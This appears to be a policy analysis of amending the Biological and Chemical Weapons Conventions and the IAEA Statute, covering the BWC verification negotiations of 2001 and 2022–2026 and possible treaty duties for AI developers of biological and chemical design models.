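The understanding achieved most of what Iran wanted on the question of use. Unlike an amendment, it took effect at once and did not divide the parties between two texts. It also reduced the main danger of a later amendment, which was that a state could reject adding the word "use" to the treaty and then claim that the old text allowed use. That claim would be harder to make because the parties had already declared that the old text did not allow it.

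The declaration succeeded because no government openly defended a right to use biological weapons. Delegations disagreed about whether the Convention's text was clear enough, so they could all accept the declaration without giving anything up.

The understanding also has better legal support than the OPCW's interpretation concerning anaesthetic aerosols, which its Conference adopted over objections. However, about 60 of the BWC's parties were absent in 1996, though none seems to have objected afterwards, and the next three final declarations repeated the understanding. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee reported a draft resolution welcoming those reaffirmations.

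An understanding is still weaker than treaty text. The word "effectively" indicates that the ban on use depends on inference. A lawyer who wants to show that the BWC bans use has to cite the declarations as well as Article I, whereas an amended Article I would have been enough. The parties also have no duty to repeat an understanding at every Review Conference. If a conference ends without a final declaration, earlier declarations still stand, but the parties lose the chance to confirm or extend them.

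Pearson's paper illustrates the second problem. Pearson wanted the 2001 conference to confirm that the BWC bans a government from attacking people, animals or crops on its own territory. He also wanted the conference to affirm that a state could use biological agents against drug crops at home, which would imply that it could not do so in another country without that country's consent. The conference produced no final declaration, so it recorded neither point.

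Consensus can also weaken an understanding before the parties adopt it. In 1996 the United States proposed mild wording on the biological weapons programmes that Iraq and Russia had acknowledged. All parties could condemn the use of biological weapons in general, but neither Iraq nor Russia wanted a specific mention. Because the declaration needed consensus, they could keep their own cases out of it, and the final text names neither country.

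An understanding also does not change national law. A prosecutor needs a criminal statute to charge someone with using a biological weapon. Ratifying an amendment might have led parliaments to check whether their laws covered use, although prosecutors could charge most attackers under a law against possession anyway.

The declaration could not withdraw any state's reservation to the Geneva Protocol. Iran's amendment would not have done so either, because the Protocol is a separate treaty. But the amendment would have put a clear ban on use into the BWC, and a state that accepted it could hardly have relied on its old reservation against other states that had also accepted it. By 1997 some states had already withdrawn their reservations, either for biological weapons alone or for chemical weapons as well.

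In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court explicitly banned the use of biological weapons in a different treaty, the court's founding Rome Statute. They adopted an amendment that makes using these weapons in armed conflict a war crime. The amendment covers the criminal responsibility of individuals and leaves the BWC's text unchanged.

### Iran's position since 1996

Tuzmukhamedov wrote in January 2021 that there had been no BWC amendments. He may also have meant that none had been proposed, which would overlook Iran's proposal. A background paper published in March by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, also suggests that Iran's amendment had not been adopted, because its list of the acts banned by Article I still does not include use.

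Iran was still asking for the change at the Ninth Review Conference in November 2022, 26 years after first proposing it. Asadollah Eshragh Jahromi, speaking for Iran's foreign ministry, called the absence of an explicit ban on use a "legal deficit and gap" and asked the conference to reaffirm the need to amend the title and Article I (Eshragh Jahromi, 2022, *Statement by HE. Mr Asadollah Eshragh Jahromi*). The conference did not issue a final declaration, so it neither endorsed his request nor repeated the understanding on use.

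In his statement to the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, Iran's ambassador in Geneva urged states to withdraw their Geneva Protocol reservations and called for a legally binding instrument on compliance, but did not mention the amendment (Bahreini, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali BAHREINI before the 2025 Meeting*). This may reflect a change in priorities, but one omission does not show that Iran has given up the proposal. Unlike a Review Conference, an annual meeting does not review the treaty article by article. The next Review Conference is due by the end of 2027.

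## Attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

While Iran was proposing to add one word to the BWC, other parties were working on a much larger addition, a system for checking whether states comply. Their first attempt produced a draft protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Their second is a working group that the Ninth Review Conference created in 2022, and its last scheduled session is in December 2026. Even if the group succeeds, its main result on verification will be more talks.

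### Why states chose a protocol

The lack of inspections became harder to defend in the early 1990s. UN inspectors were investigating Iraq's biological weapons programme, and Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a large one after joining the convention. In 1991 the Third Review Conference asked government experts to assess possible verification measures on scientific and technical grounds. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone but some could be useful in combination.

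A majority of the parties then asked for a special conference, a step that Iran's proposed amendment never reached. The conference met in September 1994 and set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

That instrument could have been an amendment, but an amendment offered few advantages over a protocol. Either would have bound only the states that accepted it, and an amendment would also have had to meet Article XI's majority threshold, whereas the drafters of a protocol can set their own threshold. A protocol can also create an organisation with its own budget, voting rules and annexes without reopening the 1972 text. The drawback is the same uneven coverage as with the nuclear Additional Protocol, since a state with something to hide can stay out.

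### The draft protocol

The Ad Hoc Group began work in January 1995 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat who chaired it for most of its existence. At its sixth session, in March 1997, 51 parties attended and had 38 new working papers to consider. The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) prints the proposals of the time, with square brackets around text that delegations had not agreed on.

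The system would have started with declarations, which each state would submit within about 60 days of the protocol taking effect for it and then every year. States would have to list their biodefence programmes, the facilities taking part in them, and vaccine factories. Other proposals covered laboratories with the highest levels of containment, sites working with listed pathogens, large fermentation plants and aerosol test chambers. Some delegations wanted states to describe past weapons programmes as far back as 1946.

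On the forms, a biodefence laboratory might have to report its floor area at each containment level, how many scientists it employed, where its money came from and which agents it studied.

Investigations would examine suspected violations. In a facility investigation, inspectors would enter a site that another party suspected of prohibited work. A field investigation would cover an area where people, animals or plants had been exposed to a biological agent, for example after an unusual outbreak.

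Visits were the most disputed part. Inspectors would go to declared sites without anyone having accused the state of a violation, mainly to encourage states to declare accurately. In March 2001 Tóth circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages that included visits to randomly selected sites, visits to clear up doubts about a declaration, and visits that a state could request for technical help.

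### Whether definitions would amend Article I

Some delegations wanted the protocol to define the terms in Article I so that inspectors would know what to look for. A footnote in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) records other delegations' objection that any such definition would have "the effect of amending the Convention outside the legal provisions of Article XI". It also records the reply that verification could not work without definitions and that they would not amend the convention. The footnote is attached to six terms, including "biological agents", "toxin" and "purposes not prohibited by the Convention".

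One of the six supports the objectors' case. The draft defined "hostile purposes" as the use of biological weapons by a state, but Article I's ban on delivery equipment also covers equipment meant for use by others. Under the narrower definition, a government could argue that the ban did not cover a sprayer built for a terrorist group.

A bracketed heading would have limited the definitions to the protocol, reducing the problem but not removing it. States that joined the protocol would still have agreed on what the words meant, and a lawyer could have cited that agreement when interpreting Article I between those states.

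The draft handled pathogens more safely, because it listed agents only to determine what states had to declare. An unlisted agent could still be a banned weapon, as can a chemical that isn't on the CWC's schedules.

### The American rejection, July 2001

The Ad Hoc Group opened its 24th session on 23 July 2001, and most of the states that spoke were willing to finish the negotiation on the basis of Tóth's text. Two days later the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that further redrafting would not change this.

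His main reason was that the protocol would not catch violators. A biological weapons programme can fit into a small building and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant or a brewery, and a government that had one would leave the building off its declaration. Supporters replied that they had never promised certain detection, but that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. They added that investigations would give states an agreed way to check suspicions, where none otherwise existed.

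The inspections in Iraq provided evidence both for and against verification. UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have given its inspectors, yet Iraq took about four years to admit to an offensive programme. But the inspectors got that admission partly by tracing imports of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, and showing that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use.

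The United States also argued that visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. It had more at stake than most countries because it had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host restrict what inspectors saw, and that chemical companies were already subject to inspections under the CWC. European governments with large drug industries were ready to accept the text. That September, The New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects, including one that had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Critics suspected that the government had wanted to keep such work out of its declarations.

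Third, the United States feared that the protocol would help other countries challenge the export controls coordinated through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of mostly Western states. Iran and several other developing countries did want the protocol to help them do this, and one of their complaints about the compromise text was that it left each state to decide on its own exports.

The first objection was the strongest, because a determined government probably could have evaded the protocol. But this was a better reason for more intrusive inspections than for none, and the United States was unwilling to accept those either. It suggested instead that states pass stronger criminal laws and improve the UN's procedure for investigating alleged attacks.

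The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so it could not continue without the United States. Several delegations wanted to continue, and *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) notes that they could have if the group had not required consensus. The remaining states could also have adopted a protocol among themselves, but a system that left out the largest biotechnology industry had little appeal. On the last day of the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference broke up and did not resume for a year.

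In December 2025 Iran's ambassador, Bahreini, said that the United States had obstructed a legally binding instrument in 2001 and that voluntary measures could not replace one.

### The Working Group of 2022

For the next two decades the parties met every year to discuss subjects such as laboratory security and disease surveillance, but did not negotiate on verification. That changed in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference decided by consensus to create the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, though it issued no final declaration. An American statement, republished by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, called the outcome "a step forward", although it lacked some improvements that the United States had proposed.

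The group's task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. It has seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states exposed to a biological attack
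- organisation, institutions and finance

The Review Conference gave the group 60 working days over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus. Delegates agree to each paragraph of its report only provisionally, so a state can withdraw its consent to any paragraph if the group does not agree on the whole report.

The draft report would create two bodies. One would promote cooperation under Article X of the BWC, which gives parties a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It would have a small steering group, an advisory group of all parties and a fund of voluntary contributions.

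The other body would advise on science and technology. It would have a Review Group, open to all parties, that reports every year, a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, and temporary groups for particular questions. The Chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, based the body's reporting powers on those of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Delegates have deliberately kept the texts on the two bodies parallel because some governments will accept scientific advice only if cooperation gets equal treatment.

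The draft's only proposal on verification is for the Tenth Review Conference to set up another working group. That group would discuss what verification should cover, which methods could work and whether any measures should be legally binding.

### Kazakhstan's proposed agency

Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) proposes a body closer to the OPCW, an International Agency for Biological Security with a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The agency would take over the convention's confidence-building measures, the yearly reports states submit on their laboratories, outbreaks and biodefence work. It would also run the cooperation fund, host the scientific advisers and help with UN investigations of alleged attacks.

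The draft is a separate treaty, open to BWC parties. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opens for signature. The agency could therefore start with 30 fewer states than a BWC amendment needs.

Kazakhstan's draft leaves the hardest part, how the agency would verify compliance, to a "Verification Annex to the Convention" that the BWC's parties would adopt at some future date. Until then, the agency's staff could only prepare for possible inspections. The draft does not explain how the parties would adopt the annex. Making it part of the BWC would presumably require an amendment under Article XI, in which case the separate treaty would only have postponed the problem of amending the BWC.

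The draft's amendment clause follows the CWC's but is stricter, because every member would have to ratify an amendment, including those that had abstained or been absent. Under the assumptions of the earlier CWC example, an agency with 65 members would have about a 52 per cent chance of completing an amendment within ten years. The draft has no quicker procedure for changing its annexes, so even a technical correction would have to go through the same process. Its conference would decide matters of substance by consensus "as far as possible", and the draft does not provide for a vote if consensus fails.

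The idea has made modest progress. In December 2025 Kazakhstan got the phrase "international agency for biological security" into the draft report's section on verification. Germany wanted to change the wording, but no other delegation supported the change that day. When Germany tried again the next day, with support from Kazakhstan and others, Meyer refused to reopen a paragraph that delegates had already agreed on (CBW Events, *Slow, slow, park, park, slow*, 2025).

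### December 2025: the group runs out of time

The seventh session, from 8 to 12 December 2025, was supposed to be the last. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned on the first morning that failure would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

Delegates had 29 pages to review, one paragraph at a time. They had reached page 8 by Tuesday night, near the bottom of page 9 on Wednesday and only the top of page 21 when the meeting closed on Friday. They had provisionally agreed on about half the text. They adopted a short procedural report, and Meyer called another meeting for February.

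No state formally vetoed the report. Russia spoke more often than any other state, suggesting changes and responding to other delegations' amendments. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the CBW Events reports, could not tell whether Russia wanted a better text or was using up time instead of openly blocking consensus. Iran kept proposing amendments that no other state had supported in earlier sessions. The United States refused to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that it had favoured in 2022, unless the same paragraph also mentioned other guidelines.

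Meyer tried to stop single delegations from holding up the work. At Canada's suggestion, he began rejecting any amendment that only one state supported, and told delegates that "consensus here is not a veto". This saved time on individual paragraphs, but a lone state could still refuse to adopt the final report.

The annual Meeting of States Parties followed on 15 December. The Review Conference had set aside three days a year for these meetings, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). This one opened and closed on the same day because Russia repeated its procedural objections from the previous two years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The dispute is about how observers may take part. Delegates used some of the time freed by the early close to continue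 negotiating the Working Group's report.

### February 2026: the scope of verification

During the eighth session, from 9 to 13 February, the share of the text with at least informal agreement rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus in favour of a follow-up group on verification, but delegates disagreed about what the group should discuss.

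The United States wanted the talks to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted the talks to cover every article, including the right to peaceful cooperation in Article X, so that a state could also complain about export restrictions. Others pointed out that the convention has other prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on helping anyone else acquire biological weapons.

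Meyer's draft reused the 2022 phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations insisted that only legally binding verification could be effective, while others thought that voluntary measures could reinforce a binding core. After consulting the delegations, a Dutch diplomat concluded that Meyer's original wording was still the best basis for a compromise.

States were similarly divided over the new bodies. Some wanted them to act only by consensus, and wanted only Review Conferences to take important decisions. Others proposed giving the annual meeting more power, because they feared that a matter left unsettled at one Review Conference would wait five years for the next. Russia called the week's work a "first reading", a description Meyer firmly rejected after months of negotiation.

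### August 2026: 93.5 per cent

The ninth session met from 17 to 21 August. A week earlier, ministers from Iran and Russia had agreed to cooperate more closely in several international forums, including the BWC. Guthrie names these two as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) shows that the United States was also alone in its position on several points that week.

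Meyer opened the session hoping to confirm paragraphs that delegates had already agreed informally, but the first one he read out drew an objection. He adjourned early and told the delegates to go home and decide whether they wanted to be serious.

The United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" and wanted to delete the reference to the Tianjin guidelines. It was the only delegation not to accept wording on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. It also opposed letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the EU, pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

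From Wednesday, delegates worked mainly in small closed groups, which were more productive. The table shows where the main disputes stood at the end of the week.

| Issue | What delegates disagreed about | On 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of verification talks | Whether to cover only the bans or the whole convention | Nearly all sub-paragraphs agreed, using language from Article I |
| Confidence-building measures | How to treat earlier proposals, including Russia's on military laboratories abroad | Agreed |
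| Sanctions and export refusals | Whether importing countries could challenge them | Partly agreed |
| Cooperation fund | Whether donors outside the convention could contribute | No agreement reported |
| Consensus in the new bodies | Whether every decision should require it | Postponed |
| Annual meeting | Whether it could direct the new bodies | Postponed |

The convention's support staff calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text had formal or informal agreement by the end. That figure overstates how close the group is to success, because much of the agreed text is routine and the two postponed issues determine whether a single state could stop the new bodies from working.

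### The last session and the Tenth Review Conference

The Working Group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting runs from 14 to 16 December and should set dates for the Tenth Review Conference, which is due in 2027.

If the group adopts its report, the Review Conference still has to approve the new bodies. Meyer has suggested looking for ways to let the conference put some of the decisions into effect immediately, because it might otherwise only start a process that the next Review Conference, in 2032, would have to complete. The follow-up group on verification would begin roughly where the Ad Hoc Group began in 1995, with the form and content of any binding measures still to negotiate.

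If the group fails, the Review Conference will have little to build on. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was still optimistic but that the process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered about using another forum. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice is the Geneva Protocol, which covers the use of biological weapons and has no article on peaceful cooperation to bargain over. But a system based on the Protocol would deal mainly with past attacks and would do little to detect a weapons programme before an attack.

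Last-minute agreement is possible, since diplomats often save their concessions for the final days. The August session gives some reason for optimism, because the group settled most of the wording on verification, historically the most contentious subject. However, the group needs every delegation's consent, and at least three have shown they are willing to hold out alone.

### Artificial intelligence in the BWC talks

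On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. He did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it flagged a state.

The announcement suggested a change from 2001, when the United States argued that the convention could not be verified in the traditional way. But in the Working Group, American delegates have since tried to narrow the scope of the verification talks and questioned the reference to binding measures. The CBW Events account of the August 2026 session mentions no American proposal for an AI system. That account is selective, and much of the week was held in private, so American officials may have raised the idea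 informally or worked on it outside Geneva.

An AI system could compare states' reports with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for people to examine. Governments could do this with public information and without a new treaty. But the official data are incomplete, and nobody checks the reports for accuracy. By 9 December 2025, states had submitted a record 117 confidence-building reports for the year, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025), so more than a third of the parties had not sent one. If the system flagged a laboratory, the BWC would give inspectors no right to enter it. An accused government could also reject the result by attacking the model or its data, much as Russia rejects the findings of the OPCW's human investigators.

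Delegates have also discussed AI as a threat. Opening the August session, Meyer referred to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse. In September 2025, for example, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. In a November 2026 paper for UNIDIR, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava argued that measures to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

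AI has been less prominent in the formal proposals for the final stage of negotiations. The August session opened with one working paper from states, in which Iran called for a ban on attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

The proposed scientific body would be the natural place to examine biological design tools, and one of its temporary groups could do so between Review Conferences. Delegates have agreed that such a group should normally have 60 days' notice of a meeting, or less if its members consent. Its mandate might be contentious. In December 2025 Iran argued that biological advances with a significant chemical aspect belong under the CWC instead. Guthrie objected that if the CWC's parties reasoned the same way about biology, neither treaty would cover work that combined biology and chemistry. Designing a toxin with AI could be such work, although both conventions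 already ban toxins as weapons.

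## What adding AI obligations by amendment would require

A government that used an AI model to design a pathogen or a nerve agent as a weapon would already be breaking the BWC or the CWC, because the general-purpose criterion covers a weapon however its makers designed it. The treaties contain much less about the companies that build and run AI models, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. An amendment would have to add duties for those companies, or for the governments that oversee them.

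### Duties that already reach some AI services

Both bans also forbid helping others. Under Article III of the BWC, a party may not transfer banned items to anyone, and may not "in any way" assist a state, a group of states or an international organisation to acquire them. A ministry that ran a biological design model for another country's weapons programme would breach this article even if it shipped no equipment. Article III does not mention help for individuals or terrorist groups. Tuzmukhamedov records that one arms control authority thought the article covered such help anyway, and that the UN Security Council closed the gap in 2004 with resolution 1540, which bars states from supporting non-state actors seeking such weapons. The CWC has no such gap because its Article I forbids a party to help "anyone" do what the convention prohibits.

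These duties bind governments and reach companies through national law. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII of the CWC requires each party to have criminal laws that cover people and companies. A firm that knowingly helped a customer plan to produce a nerve agent for an attack should therefore face prosecution in any country that has carried out its obligations.

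The difficult cases are those in which the firm does not know that its model is being misused. If a chatbot answers a terrorist's question and nobody at the company notices, it is hard to argue that the company assisted an attack. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn what people do with it.

The word "prevent" in Article IV gives governments a way to deal with such cases. A government could decide that it cannot prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory unless it makes developers put safeguards on their models, and it could already legislate on that basis. But the BWC leaves each government to judge which measures are necessary, so another party could do nothing about AI and still claim to comply. India has proposed a framework for national measures that would cover high-risk agents, oversight of research with possible military uses,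 domestic reporting, incidents and training, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. Parties could add AI models to such a list without amending the convention.

The IAEA Statute has no comparable ban to build on. A state with an Additional Protocol must report some fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. This presumably includes research done with AI models, but the duty applies to the research and not the model.

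### Duties that are missing

None of the three treaties requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to restrict the model if tests find them. The treaties also don't require anyone to report a large training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model, and they give inspectors no routine right to enter a data centre and check what its chips are doing. A CWC challenge inspection could in principle include a data centre, but only to investigate a suspected breach of the chemical weapons ban.

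The need for testing is easiest to see in chemistry. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of 15 experts, describes a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. Some resembled known chemical weapons. The experts list precautions vendors of such tools could take, including checking who their users are, filtering out requests for prohibited chemicals, and running "red-flag" tests before release. They also warn that some vendors may give access without robust checks. The CWC does not oblige vendors to take any of these precautions.

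Any amendment would need the participation of the countries where AI developers are based. The United States and China have the leading developers, and Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates also have sizeable AI industries or large data centres. All nine belong to the IAEA and are parties to both weapons conventions. Israel belongs only to the IAEA. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, belongs to none of the three, although IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material under older agreements.

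### A computing function for the IAEA

Suppose a member proposed giving the IAEA the new function of inspecting computing facilities above a certain size and reporting whether their operators were training AI models that states had agreed not to train. Adding one sentence to the Statute would not be enough, because it refers to atomic energy almost everywhere. The table is based on the text in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) and on the Statute's later articles.

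| Article | Present text | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| II, objectives | Limited to atomic energy | Add the supervision of advanced computing |
| III.A, functions | Seven functions, all tied to atomic energy | Add an eighth |
| XII, safeguards | Inspectors' rights concern nuclear material and facilities | Add access to data centres and their records |
| XX, definitions | Defines nuclear materials | Define a computing facility, and let the Board adjust the size |

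The drafters would probably leave Article VI unchanged, because changing the Board's composition would reopen the argument over seats. A Board chosen partly for nuclear expertise would then supervise AI.

The amendment alone would also give inspectors little to do. Just as the NPT was needed to oblige states to request nuclear safeguards, a second treaty would be needed to specify which training runs were forbidden. The amendment could specify them itself, but states would then have to negotiate the substance of AI policy as well as a change to the organisation's functions.

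A government that wanted to avoid amending the Statute could argue from the wording of Article III.A.5. This lets the IAEA apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask, and to a single state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if that state asks. Only the second phrase mentions atomic energy, so two states with an AI agreement might claim that the first lets them call in IAEA inspectors. They could also cite the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, in which the agency's legal office accepts that the Statute can provide a basis for its work by implication.

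This argument is clever but weak. Article III.A.5 begins with fissionable materials, and Article II confines the agency's objectives to atomic energy. The International Court of Justice's rejection of the World Health Organization's request for an opinion in 1996 also suggests that an agency has to stay within its field. Members could test the argument, because Article XVII lets the General Conference or the Board ask the Court for an opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Until the Court gave one, a state that disliked the inspections could call them unlawful.

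Under the formal procedure, the amendment would need 121 acceptances, and no single country could veto it. But it would be hard to do without the United States, China, Russia and India, none of which has accepted either of the 1999 amendments.

If the amendment did enter into force, it would bind those four as well unless they left the agency. Leaving would mean giving up their seats on the body that oversees nuclear inspections in other countries. That would help keep reluctant members in, but the arrangement also puts the nuclear system at risk. In the United States, a formal refusal by the Senate could end most of the legal authority for taking part in the agency. A dispute about data centres could then weaken uranium inspections, and few supporters of AI regulation would think the amendment worth that.

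### A duty to declare chemical AI models under the CWC

Suppose new text in the CWC required each party to declare every AI system on its territory trained to predict the toxicity of chemicals or to plan their synthesis. A full amendment would need 97 votes in favour and none against. States may be tempted instead to put the duty in the Verification Annex, as a change that needs no ratification.

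To qualify for the simplified procedure in Article XV of the CWC, the change would have to relate "only" to administrative or technical matters. Article VI already obliges parties to accept verification at scheduled-chemical facilities and at "other facilities as specified in the Verification Annex". Since the annex determines which other sites are covered, supporters could argue that adding another type only fills in a technical detail.

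But the annex also defines a facility as an industrial site with equipment for producing, processing or consuming chemicals. Running an AI model on rented servers involves no such equipment. The parties could rewrite the definition, but that would extend the convention to an industry they never agreed to open to inspection. None of the three past annex changes went nearly that far. Germany argued in 2004 that even a new deadline was a matter of substance, so governments could certainly argue the same about a new industry.

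On a fair reading, the duty fails the test. It might pass anyway, because governments apply the test themselves, and a two-thirds vote in the Conference could overrule any objection. The outvoted states would have a better case than Russia had in 2018, when the Conference only gave the secretariat a task. They would probably refuse to declare anything. Coverage would then be voluntary in practice, much as under a protocol, but states would also dispute whether the duty was binding.

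Even states willing to accept a duty to declare AI models would have difficulty defining which models it covers. The model in the toxicity study was a commercial drug-discovery tool, so a duty broad enough to cover it would also cover much of the pharmaceutical industry. A duty limited to specialised models would exclude general-purpose chatbots that can discuss chemistry, although the OPCW's experts count large language models among the tools that people could misuse.

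A narrower duty has a better chance. Some laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet and have robots do the chemistry. The OPCW's experts cite a count of 15 organisations running such "cloud labs", and they worry that a customer could design and make a complex molecule without handling its ingredients. A cloud lab is at least a physical site with chemicals in it. If it already had to declare its work, requiring it to declare remote control by customers as well would look like an ordinary technical change.

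The parties can also add new chemicals to the schedules, whether or not AI helped find them. The experts recommend that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals around known agents and to look for production routes that avoid scheduled precursors. If this work revealed a serious gap, a state could propose closing it through the annex procedure, which would regulate the chemicals but not the AI models.

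The broad duty properly requires a full amendment, which any of the 193 parties could defeat. Both leading AI powers have taken an interest in the subject. China organised a four-day workshop with the OPCW in Shanghai, described in OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), and the United States and the EU helped to pay for the expert group. But these activities were mainly about how AI might help inspectors and improve safety, so a government could support them and still vote against making its drug companies declare their models.

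### A duty to safeguard biological design models under the BWC

Biological design models are AI systems that are trained on genetic or protein sequences and propose new ones. The hypothetical amendment to the BWC would oblige each party to make developers test these models and apply safeguards before release. In August 2026, after researchers published their AI-designed viruses in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote in the same journal that the ability to compose viral genomes now existed but "the governance to safely steer it does not" (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon*). These viruses infect only bacteria, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. The same work could therefore lead to new treatments, so the amendment would require safeguards rather than a ban.

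If the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention managed to agree on the text of an AI amendment, no state could veto it. The amendment would enter into force once 95 parties accepted it, but it would bind only those that did. All the main AI countries except Israel are parties, and each could decline the amendment without penalty.

A country's decision to stay out would matter more for AI obligations than in an ordinary inspection system, where inspectors can still visit laboratories in other countries. A model released for download in one country is available everywhere within minutes, and a company that dislikes the rules can move its AI work abroad more easily than a vaccine maker can move a factory. An amendment accepted by ninety-five countries, but not by the United States and China, would cover few of the leading developers. Acceptance by those two countries would cover many more,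 but would not be enough to bring the amendment into force.

The parties could get part of the effect of an amendment from an additional understanding. At the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, they could declare that the measures Article IV requires include safeguards on biological design models. This would be a more natural reading than finding the same duty in Article I, because Article IV already requires prevention. The declaration would need no ratification and would apply to all parties at once. But every delegation would have to agree, and in the Working Group the United States has questioned even a reference to possible legally binding measures. The compromise would probably be a sentence about considering safeguards "as appropriate", which would create no obligation.

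### Published proposals and their routes

The proposals governments, experts and campaigners made in 2025 and 2026 differ in how much new law they would need. Those below do not use the amendment articles.

Most of the OPCW experts' 16 recommendations need no new law. The experts say the organisation should keep a list of vendors of AI synthesis tools, warn them about the convention, and draw up a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, for national authorities. They also say it should hire AI specialists and build its own tools for processing declarations and training inspectors. They do not recommend an amendment or a requirement for states to declare AI models. This is weak evidence against either idea, because the group's terms of reference covered six technical areas and did not include redesigning the treaty. In December 2025, OPCW (2025) reported that some members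 had discussed self-regulation and "safety by design" for developers. For the BWC, Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* recommends testing uses of the proposed American AI verification system that are compatible with the current treaty.

Other proposals would have states agree on standards or on a new reading of existing treaty text. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025), speaking for a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked CWC parties to develop norms on permissible uses of AI in chemical industries, but did not specify the norms' legal form. Britain wants to update verification for new technology, partly through the CWC's 2028 Review Conference, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW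 113th Executive Council*. In November 2026 it told the CWC's Conference of the States Parties that AI could change the nature of the chemical threat, in a statement published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Britain did not specify a legal route in either statement.

*Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), a paper for an NTI-sponsored competition, offers the most detailed new reading. It proposes that a Review Conference or a special meeting affirm that biological weapons include "digital systems, computer code, or other means of delivery" designed to enable the production or use of harmful agents for hostile purposes. In one example, a hacker alters an order at a DNA synthesis company so that the company's machine prints the code for a toxin.

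Part of this could pass as interpretation. Article I already bans toxins whatever their method of production, and malicious software in a delivery system could plausibly be treated as equipment. But Borkar and colleagues would also cover attacks that cut off a vital biological product, and they cite the malware that stopped vaccine production at the drug company Merck in 2017. Such an attack uses no biological agent, so covering it would change the treaty. Even their full definition would not apply to ordinary AI developers, because a model that a company builds for medical research, for example, is not designed for hostile purposes, however dangerous it might be if misused.

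An agreed reading of a treaty is faster than an amendment because no parliament has to act. However, it requires consensus and cannot create a registry or an inspectorate.

Proposals for inspectorates tend to call for new treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty to set up an international AI safety agency, Tolga Bilge has drafted one with a commission for safety and cooperation, and Miotti and Wasil propose a UN treaty prohibiting dangerous AI, with an organisation to monitor and enforce it. The review also describes the opposite view, that governments should coordinate existing bodies, and notes that two countries might agree a treaty sooner.

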